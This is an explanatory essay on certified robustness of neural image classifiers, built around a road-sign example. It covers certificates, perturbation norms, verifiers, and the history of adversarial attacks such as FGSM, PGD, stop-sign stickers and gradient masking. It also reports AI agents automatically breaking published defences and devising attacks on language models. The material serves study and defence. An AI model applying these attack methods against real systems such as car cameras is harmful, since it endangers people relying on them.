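# Certified robustness of deployed image classifiers and what technical standards can require

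## What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that an image classifier gives the same answer for every altered version of a particular image inside a stated set. An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers are interested in such proofs because classifiers built on neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The alteration can often be too small for a person to notice.

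The running example here is an invented classifier for a car's camera system. It takes a 32×32-pixel colour crop showing one road sign and sorts it into one of 43 classes, such as "stop" or "speed limit 30". The set-up resembles a real benchmark of 51,840 images of German road signs in 43 classes, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues presented in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). The images came from about ten hours of video recorded while driving. *DARTS* (2018), a paper on fooling sign recognition in autonomous cars, used this benchmark's images in colour at 32×32 pixels.

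### The classifier as a function

A colour pixel holds three brightness values, for red, green and blue, so a 32×32 crop is a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 converts it to a scale from 0 to 1, which is usually used to state the size of a change. The classifier turns the 3,072 numbers into 43 scores, one per class, and outputs the class with the highest score.

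*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), a joint standard on formal methods from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, models a classifier in much the same way. Treating the classifier as a fixed function makes proof possible, because whether any allowed change to a given image alters the classifier's output then has a definite yes or no answer, whether or not anyone can find it.

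A margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. If "speed limit 30" scores 9.1 and "speed limit 80" scores 6.4, the margin against "speed limit 80" is 2.7. The road-sign classifier has 42 margins for every crop, one per rival class, and its prediction cannot change while all 42 stay above zero. Many certification methods therefore try to show that no allowed change can reduce any margin to zero.

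### The size of a change

"Allowed" needs an exact meaning. The set of altered versions that a guarantee covers is its perturbation set, and the commonest way to define one is to put a limit, the budget ε, on the size of the change. Three measures of size dominate the literature:

- The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value.
- The ℓ2 size is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares, take the square root.
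- The ℓ1 size is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs.

They rank the same alterations very differently, as a few changes to a road-sign crop show.

| Change to the 3,072 values | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 values change by 0.1 each | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |

Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change every pixel slightly but cannot add a single bright dot, which an ℓ2 budget of 1 would allow. These measures do not track human eyesight well. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats them as explicit models of what an attacker may do, not as theories of what looks similar to a person.

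Even a small ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows about 10^3780 versions of one crop, because each stored value away from the ends of the scale can take 17 settings (its own, eight above and eight below). A certificate has to cover all of these versions, while testing can only sample them.

### One image or every image

Write f for the classifier, x for the image and x′ for an altered version. The classifier is robust at x with budget ε if

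f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where the double bars stand for whichever measure of size the guarantee uses. This is the local robustness statement, and a certificate is a proof of it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certifiable networks, use the same definition. It names a particular function, image, measure and budget, and a proof for one combination does not automatically carry over to another.

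The formula does not include the correct class. If the classifier labels a "speed limit 30" sign as "speed limit 80", a certificate for that crop proves only that every nearby version will also be classified as 80. Brau and colleagues note that the certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true class at the moment of use, and they know of no method that comes close.

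No useful classifier satisfies the statement for all images, so it cannot be proved once for all of them. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a short argument. If two images get different answers, the answer must change somewhere on the straight line between them. Near that point, images that are arbitrarily close together fall into different classes, so the statement fails however small ε is. For road signs, most images on that line would be blends of two signs that no camera will ever record, but a claim about all inputs includes them.

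Global guarantees therefore need a weaker statement. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, let the classifier abstain and require that no two images within ε of each other receive different real classes. A classifier can meet this requirement by answering only when a certificate with budget ε/2 exists and abstaining otherwise. This works because if two images lie within ε of each other, their midpoint lies within ε/2 of both, so two certified answers must each agree with the answer at the midpoint. A classifier that always abstains also meets the requirement, so the guarantee means little without an accuracy figure. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead limits the claim to inputs that the network classifies with at least a stated confidence. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found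 no agreed definition of global robustness.

Most published certificates are local, and ISO/IEC warn that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples, even in the same data set. Certificates for 10,000 test crops allow a statistical estimate of how often similar crops would be certifiable, but a proof for a crop that the camera records tomorrow requires a new computation on that crop.

### A radius worked out by hand

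An image's robust radius is the smallest distance at which the classifier's answer can change. Linear classifiers, which only multiply each input value by a weight and add the results, are the rare case where a short formula gives this radius exactly.

Suppose a classifier sorts two-pixel images into two classes. If the pixels are x₁ and x₂, the margin of the first class over the second is 3x₁ − 4x₂, so the weights are (3, −4) and the constant term, or bias, is zero. For the image (1, 0.25), the margin is 3 − 1 = 2, so the classifier picks the first class. How far must the image move before the margin reaches zero?

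Under ℓ∞, an attacker may change each pixel by up to t. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by t reduces the margin most, by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the margin reaches zero at t = 2/7, or about 0.29. Under ℓ2, the margin falls fastest in the direction opposite the weight vector, by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance. The radius is therefore 2/5 = 0.4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.76, 0.57), where 3 × 0.76 and 4 × 0.57 both equal 2.28. Under ℓ1, the margin falls fastest when the attacker changes only the pixel with the larger weight, which gives a radius of 2/4 = 0.5.

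Zhao states the general rule for any number of inputs, which is to divide the size of the margin by the size of the weights to get the radius. The size of the weights is given by the "dual" measure, which is the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ budget, their straight-line length for ℓ2, and their largest absolute value for ℓ1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the ℓ2 radius cannot be any larger, because some change just beyond it alters the answer.

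The rule also explains how invisible changes can do harm. If a linear classifier gives each of the 3,072 values in a road-sign crop a weight of 0.01 or -0.01, changing one value by 8/255 moves the margin by about 0.0003, while changing all of them by that amount, each in the harmful direction, moves it by 0.96.

### Why a deep network has no such formula

Each layer of a neural network takes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function, most commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, use the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and acts within each region as a linear classifier with weights specific to that region.

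The linear formula is then safe only while the image stays inside its region. Adding a single ReLU to the two-pixel example makes the margin 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 10 × max(0, x₂ − 0.4). At (1, 0.25) the new term is zero, so the margin is still 2 and the old formula still gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.4. Once x₂ passes 0.4, however, the margin drops much faster. The formula therefore greatly overstates the true radius, which is about 0.24, with the nearest boundary point near (0.95, 0.49).

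Croce and colleagues note that solving the linear problem in every region and keeping the smallest distance would give the exact answer, but that there are too many regions for this to be feasible. A network with 100 ReLUs has up to 2^100 patterns of "on" and "off", more than 10^30, and their largest network had over 2.8 million neurons. Brau and colleagues report that Katz and colleagues proved exact verification of ReLU networks to be NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Particular networks can still be much easier to verify than the worst case.

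### Sound and complete verifiers

For a deep network, a method can still prove a lower bound on the exact radius. The certified radius is the largest budget for which a given method proves the answer constant around one image, so it depends on both the method and the classifier. In the original two-pixel example, a crude method might prove only that the margin falls by at most 8 per unit of ℓ2 distance, when the true figure is 5. It would then certify a radius of 2/8 = 0.25, which is valid but well below the true radius of 0.4. A faulty method that put the figure at 4 would give a radius of 0.5, to which the point (0.76, 0.57) is a counterexample.

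A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. The crude method is sound and the faulty one is not. A program that returns "unknown" for every input is also sound, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) calls such a certifier vacuous. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that is true, so when it finishes without a proof, the input is not robust. Cohen and colleagues call complete methods exact and the others conservative, because a conservative method may decline to certify an image even when no harmful change exists.

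An inconclusive result from an incomplete verifier is not evidence against the classifier. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it, while the robustness radius of a linear classifier with tiny margins can be proved exactly but is tiny. Soundness holds relative to a mathematical model of the classifier, which usually assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round their results.

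### Three accuracies and their order

Buyers and regulators usually see percentages over a test set rather than results for single images, and three of these percentages are easy to confuse. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and a verifier certifies at the stated budget. True robust accuracy is the share that the classifier gets right and that are actually robust at that budget. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the classifier still gets right after a stated set of attacks, where an attack is a search for an adversarial example.

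Suppose the road-sign classifier labels 960 of 1,000 test crops correctly. Attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 break 240 of those, which leaves 720. A sound verifier proves 580 robust at the same budget. Every one of the 580 is truly robust, because the verifier is sound. Every truly robust crop is among the 720, because no attack within the budget can succeed against it. True robust accuracy therefore lies somewhere from 58% to 72%:

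certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The 140 crops in between are undecided. Some may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed, and others may be robust, but the verifier was too weak to prove it. Better attacks can lower the upper figure and better verifiers can raise the lower one without any change to the classifier.

The ordering holds only if the verifier is sound and all the figures concern the same classifier, test images and perturbation set. It does not apply, for example, to a certified figure at 2/255 and an attack figure at 8/255. Terms also vary between papers. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of images that a verifier proves robust, which is the lower figure here rather than the upper one. A reader comparing two papers has to check which share each one counted.

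### Certificates and certified products

The word "certificate" has an older meaning in commerce. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Certification is one part of conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that something meets its requirements, which also includes testing and inspection.

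A program produces the mathematical certificate, which covers one function near one image. The commercial certificate records an organisation's judgement of a whole product against a written list of requirements, and a robustness proof can be at most one piece of the evidence. A manufacturer could therefore hold a mathematical certificate for each of 580 road-sign crops and still have no approval for the car that carries the camera. An independent body could also approve the car without seeing a proof, if the requirements it checks do not include one.

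## Adversarial examples since 2013 and why testing did not settle robustness

Researchers turned to proofs of robustness because new attacks kept overturning test results. From 2013 onwards, researchers repeatedly published defences that scored well against existing attacks, and other groups then broke them with better attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

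### The first attacks

In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues treated fooling a classifier as an optimisation problem. They computed how a trained classifier's score changed with each input value, then moved the input in the direction that lowered the score until the classification changed. They tested the attack on handwritten digits and on a detector of malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add content but not remove it. The attack also worked when the attacker could not inspect the target classifier and had to train a substitute on similar data.

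In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. They found such changes for every network they studied, including one trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person. *Position*, a critique of certified robustness by Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), still defines the basic attack in nearly the same way, except that any change of class counts.

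Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones with a different number of layers or trained on a separate part of the data. This property, called transfer, meant that the fault was not specific to one training run and that keeping a network secret would not protect it.

### Following the gradient

Most later attacks adapt the method used to train the network. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss J, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class y a low score. It uses the gradient of J, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how fast the loss changes with each pixel value, and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

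Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The attacker computes the gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in that direction. In the two-pixel linear classifier from the previous section, whose margin is 3x₁ − 4x₂, an attacker with ε = 0.3 lowers x₁ and raises x₂. The image (1, 0.25) becomes (0.7, 0.55) and the margin falls from 2 to −0.1. For a linear classifier no ℓ∞ attack does better, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, an ImageNet network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after a change of 0.007 per value, "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

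In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many small steps:

1. Start at a random point inside the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
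4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2, and perhaps run the whole search again from other starting points.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used 20 steps of 0.15ε for a version of this attack. The steps total 3ε, enough to cross the perturbation set, which is 2ε wide. If the attack finds an altered image that fools the classifier, anyone can check that the classifier is not robust for the original image. A failed attack doesn't show that it is robust, because the search may have stopped at a local maximum of the loss while a higher one existed elsewhere.

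### Attacks that survive a camera

Earlier experiments fed altered image files directly into the classifier. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered ImageNet pictures and photographed them with a phone, without carefully controlling lighting or angle. With one-step changes of up to 16/255, the network misclassified about two-thirds of the photographed images. Subtler changes from multi-step attacks survived printing and photographing less well.

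Other groups altered objects. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition network identify the wearer as a chosen other person. Indoors, the attack worked on about 16% to 100% of the images, depending on the wearer and the target. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier classified it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, designed the surface of a 3D-printed turtle to fool a network on average over many simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs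 and as a turtle in two.

The attackers in all four cases had full knowledge of the target network, and they mostly chose the scenes. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that the stickers did not work on detectors, the programs that first have to find a sign in a wider scene. Song, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) responded in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* with new stickers that hid a stop sign from one detector in 63.5% of outdoor video frames.

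Adversarial examples also work in the physical world, though their success rates depend heavily on conditions. Stickers and printed frames change a few pixels by a lot, so guarantees that cover only small changes to each pixel do not apply to them.

### Training against the attack

The obvious remedy is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and cut one network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Such networks often remained open to multi-step attacks. Madry and colleagues therefore wrote down the goal as a min-max problem:

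minimise over θ the average, over training images, of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ is the network's weights and δ is the change to the image. The inner part searches for the worst allowed change to each image, and the outer part searches for weights that keep the loss low under that change. In practice an engineer takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the altered images, and repeats. With seven PGD steps, each update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one.

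PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so adversarial training produces no proof of robustness, but it has held up well. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, Madry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists their network at 44.04% against much stronger attacks, while an ordinary network scores 0.0%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The protection also applies mainly to the kind of change used in training, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists poor transfer to other kinds of change among the method's main weaknesses.

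### Defences that fell

Many researchers looked for defenses that needed less computation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a second network on a first network's output probabilities, dividing all scores by a large constant during training and removing the constant when the network was used. On one network, this cut the success rate of a known attack from 95% to below 0.5%.

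*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) brought the success rate of attacks on defensive distillation back to 100%. That defense divides a network's scores by a constant during training and removes the constant afterwards. Removing it made the scores so large that the probabilities rounded to exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient of the loss rounded to zero. Older attacks relied on that gradient, so they failed even though the adversarial examples were still there. Carlini and Wagner used gradients of the raw scores instead. In another paper that year, they evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

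Distillation masks gradients, which means it hides the direction of attack without removing the adversarial examples. Rounding each pixel to the nearest 0.05 before classification is enough to mask the gradient of the two-pixel classifier. Small movements then leave the margin unchanged almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and FGSM changes nothing. The tester records the image as robust, although (0.7, 0.55) is still an adversarial example, with a margin of −0.1.

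*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking.

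The repairs were often simple. For a step such as rounding, the attacker runs the real classifier forwards but computes the gradient as if the step did nothing. In the example, this restores the weights (3, −4) and the attack succeeds at once. Against a defence that adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

Masked gradients leave traces in test results, and Athalye and colleagues listed several:

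- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack, which should be stronger.
- An attack that sees only the network's outputs does better than one that also uses gradients.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Accuracy stays above zero with no limit on the change, even though the attacker could then replace the whole image.

A tester who sees any of these has good reason to distrust the score. Their absence proves little.

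By 2020 most developers knew this and tested their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the specific defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences whose developers had tried to do so, and broke them all. The developers' own attacks had been too weak or aimed at the wrong part of the defence. This seems the most worrying of the three results for anyone relying on a developer's own tests, because these developers knew what had gone wrong before and still overestimated their defences.

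### A standard test and the scores in late 2026

If each team chooses its own attacks, scores are hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020) offered a fixed test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It needs no tuning, and an image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four components:

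- an automatic version of PGD that raises the usual training loss;
- a version of PGD that aims at particular wrong classes, with a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect, so the distillation effect cannot hide the gradient;
- FAB, which searches for the closest point where the answer changes;
- Square Attack, which changes square blocks of pixels at random and uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

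RobustBench ranks networks using AutoAttack. Its maintainers exclude some kinds of network, such as those with random outputs, because AutoAttack is less reliable on them. They explain in the FAQ that adaptive attacks are valuable but take too much time and cannot be standardised.

The best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2024) trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. The record for accuracy under attack has risen about 30 points in seven years from Madry and colleagues' score, but the best network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack.

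The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255. Bunzel gives the top leaderboard score as 62.12% (78.80% on unaltered images), for MeanSparse Swin-L, a 2024 network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher score, about 71%, for a much larger network trained on more than a billion web images.

There is some reason to doubt the 62.12% figure. MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations inside an already robust network. On three CIFAR-10 networks listed by RobustBench, later attacks succeeded more often than AutoAttack. Two of these networks use MeanSparse, and the third uses a different add-on (a "neural ODE" block).

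| Add-on and base network | Base network alone | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three rows, the add-on seemed to improve the network under the standard test but made it slightly worse under a proper attack. Something similar could be true of the ImageNet entry. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for a robust Swin-L without the add-on, but it tested only 1,000 images, so chance alone can move the figure by about three points.

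The label "AutoAttack" does not always mean the full test was run either. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images to save computation. That may be reasonable for research, but a buyer comparing its scores with the leaderboard's would be comparing results from different tests.

### Why adversarial examples exist

If adversarial examples were a simple training fault, better training might remove them and proofs of robustness would matter less. Researchers have offered several compatible explanations for adversarial examples.

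Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples occupy rare pockets scattered among the images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers, in which thousands of tiny pixel changes add up. The success of FGSM is good evidence for this, since a single straight step should fail on a strongly curved function. But linearity cannot fully explain the vulnerability, because networks that resisted the single step still failed against attacks that adjust their direction as the function curves.

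Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks use patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to people. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The small changes must therefore have contained information that also helps predict the class of ordinary images.

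A network can be robust by the usual measure and still draw its boundaries in places where people would not. Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust training leaves only the patterns people use. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks in these pairs matched people's choices about half the time, largely because only one of two disagreeing networks can match a given answer. The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

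One geometric explanation is that, in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every input is close to one that the network misclassifies. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Networks that made no errors on millions of random points still had errors a short distance from most of them. They proved that, for this problem, even a tiny error rate means that most points are near an error. It is unclear how far this result applies to photographs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance, nearly seven times the perturbation usually allowed. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) build on that work in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* to argue that accuracy,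 robustness and efficient certification need not conflict in principle.

Robustness may also require more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple statistical model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, and leaderboard results also suggest it. One WideResNet-28-10 network trained with 1 million synthetic images reaches 60.73%, and another of the same design trained with 20 million reaches 67.31%, although their training methods also differ.

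More data will probably not make classifiers fully robust. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al.) extrapolates from training runs to predict that robustness on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. It estimates that human performance would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer show their original class. For the same reason, a perfect score at that budget may not be desirable.

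### Automated attacks and the life of a test result

Mangal and colleagues point out that empirical robust accuracy depends on when the test is run. For most of the period since 2013, the date mattered less than it might have, because breaking a defence took an expert's time and experts tried to break few defences. AI agents are changing that because they can read code, run it and revise their approach.

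Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well an AI agent can break image defences. It contains 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent had to get the defended classifier running, make it possible to compute useful gradients, try the single-step attack FGSM, and extend it to a multi-step attack. A defence counted as broken if the classifier's accuracy under attack fell below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

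In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 running and obtained gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated software library, which suggests that old and messy code protected some defences better than their design did. Runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

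Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher figures in the July conference version of the paper. A newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the published defences on its own, and several agents together broke 37%. Some of these defences already had published attacks, so the figures are not a count of new discoveries, though giving the agents the attack papers in early trials had not helped them much.

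These scores are for models from the first half of 2025 and are best read as a minimum for late 2026. Agents have since moved from applying known attacks to devising new ones. *Claudini*, a paper from March 2026, describes agents that developed attack algorithms stronger than more than 30 existing methods, though the targets were language models, not image classifiers.

A good score from 2024 may therefore mean only that nobody competent had yet attacked the defence, and now that an attempt costs a few dollars, it is no longer safe to assume that nobody will. Developers and assessors can run the same agents before a product is released, which should catch many weak defences, but a stronger agent could still lower the score the following month.

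One older CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard, by contrast, has a proven lower bound on its accuracy under attack. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020) proved that the network classifies 32.24% of images correctly under every perturbation within a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so if the verifier is sound, no future attack within that budget can lower the score by more than another 0.4 points. The network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

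## Choosing which changes to the image the guarantee covers

An attacker can alter an image in ways that a proof doesn't cover, so an engineer who wants a useful guarantee has to write a specification before proving anything. The specification states who might alter the image and where, which alterations the guarantee covers, which images it applies to, and which wrong answers count as failures. ISO/IEC's standard on formal methods calls the set of inputs that the guarantee covers the "domain".

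### Who can alter the image, and where

Someone who uploads a photograph to a website controls every stored value and can make the tiny, exactly placed changes that ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets describe. In a car, an attacker would first have to get between the camera and the classifier. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge a common complaint that such budgets assume both too much and too little of the attacker, who has full control over the input but uses it only for small changes. An intruder who could rewrite the road-sign crop inside the car could just as easily replace it with a picture of another sign.

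An attacker who alters the physical scene cannot set pixel values directly. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which attacks traffic signs with patches along their edges, notes that physical attacks often need larger changes to survive different angles and lighting. But almost invisible alterations succeeded in three of four cases in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024), where researchers moved a camera towards printed stop signs pinned to a white wall.

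When there is no attacker, an error rate measured on representative images may be enough, because nobody chooses rain, dirt or faded paint to exploit a classifier's weak points. A certificate covers the worst case, which is more than ordinary wear and weather require.

Security analysts usually also ask what the attacker knows about the network and how often they can query it. A certificate makes these questions irrelevant for alterations inside the perturbation set.

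### Which alterations to cover

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by how much freedom they have:

- An attacker may receive an image and have to alter it so that no person can tell the difference.
- An attacker may receive an image and alter it visibly, as long as the content stays the same.
- An attacker may supply any image that would look real to a person.
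- An attacker may supply any image that carries a certain content, such as an advertisement.
- An attacker may supply anything at all.

A small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget comes closest to describing changes that are hard to see, but the match is poor. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most photographs it is a large change in these norms. Patches and rotations need their own perturbation sets and certificates.

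Even among the standard measures, the choice of measure affects which changes a guarantee covers. If an image has d values, changing every value by t gives an ℓ∞ size of t and an ℓ2 size of t√d, the largest ℓ2 size possible for that ℓ∞ size. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of r therefore covers all ℓ∞ changes up to r/√d, but not all those of any larger size. An attacker can also concentrate an ℓ2 change in a single value, which makes its ℓ∞ size equal to its ℓ2 size, so a certificate with an ℓ∞ radius of ε covers all ℓ2 changes only up to ε. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule: a radius of r in ℓp guarantees a radius of min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r in ℓq.

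| | 32×32 colour image | 224×224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| ℓ2 size of changing every value by 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| ℓ∞ budget guaranteed by an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| ℓ2 radius guaranteed by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

On a 224×224 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changing one value by half the full range, or about 16,000 of the 150,528 values by one grey level each, but not making every value one level brighter. On a 32×32 image, the same radius covers changing every value by two levels. A buyer who compares ℓ2 radii across image sizes without converting them will be misled. A standard cannot easily avoid this problem by requiring an ℓ2 guarantee large enough to include all ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, because on the 224×224 image that takes a radius of 12.2, which also includes turning a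 7×7 block of pixels from black to white.

Cullen and colleagues add that a radius means little without knowledge of the data. In one data set, every pair of images might be within an ℓ2 distance of 2, while in another, no pair might be that close.

### When the budget is too large

A larger budget covers more alterations, but some of them may turn the picture into a picture of something else. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can robustly assign two images to different classes at that budget.

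Much smaller changes than that can cause problems. Suppose a "speed limit 30" crop taken at dusk shows digits with a brightness of 0.10 on a background of 0.16. An attacker who may change each value by 0.03, slightly less than 8/255, can raise the background to 0.19 and the digits to 0.13. The attacker can also darken a few background pixels from 0.16 to 0.13, which closes the 3 into an 8. The result is an "80" with the same contrast as the original "30". A classifier certified at 8/255 on the original crop must also label this one "30", so the certificate guarantees a wrong answer.

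In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such images invariance-based adversarial examples, meaning that the true class changes but the classifier's answer does not. They made some from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for the nearest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within an ℓ∞ budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new class.

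| ℓ∞ budget | Success rate, program | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

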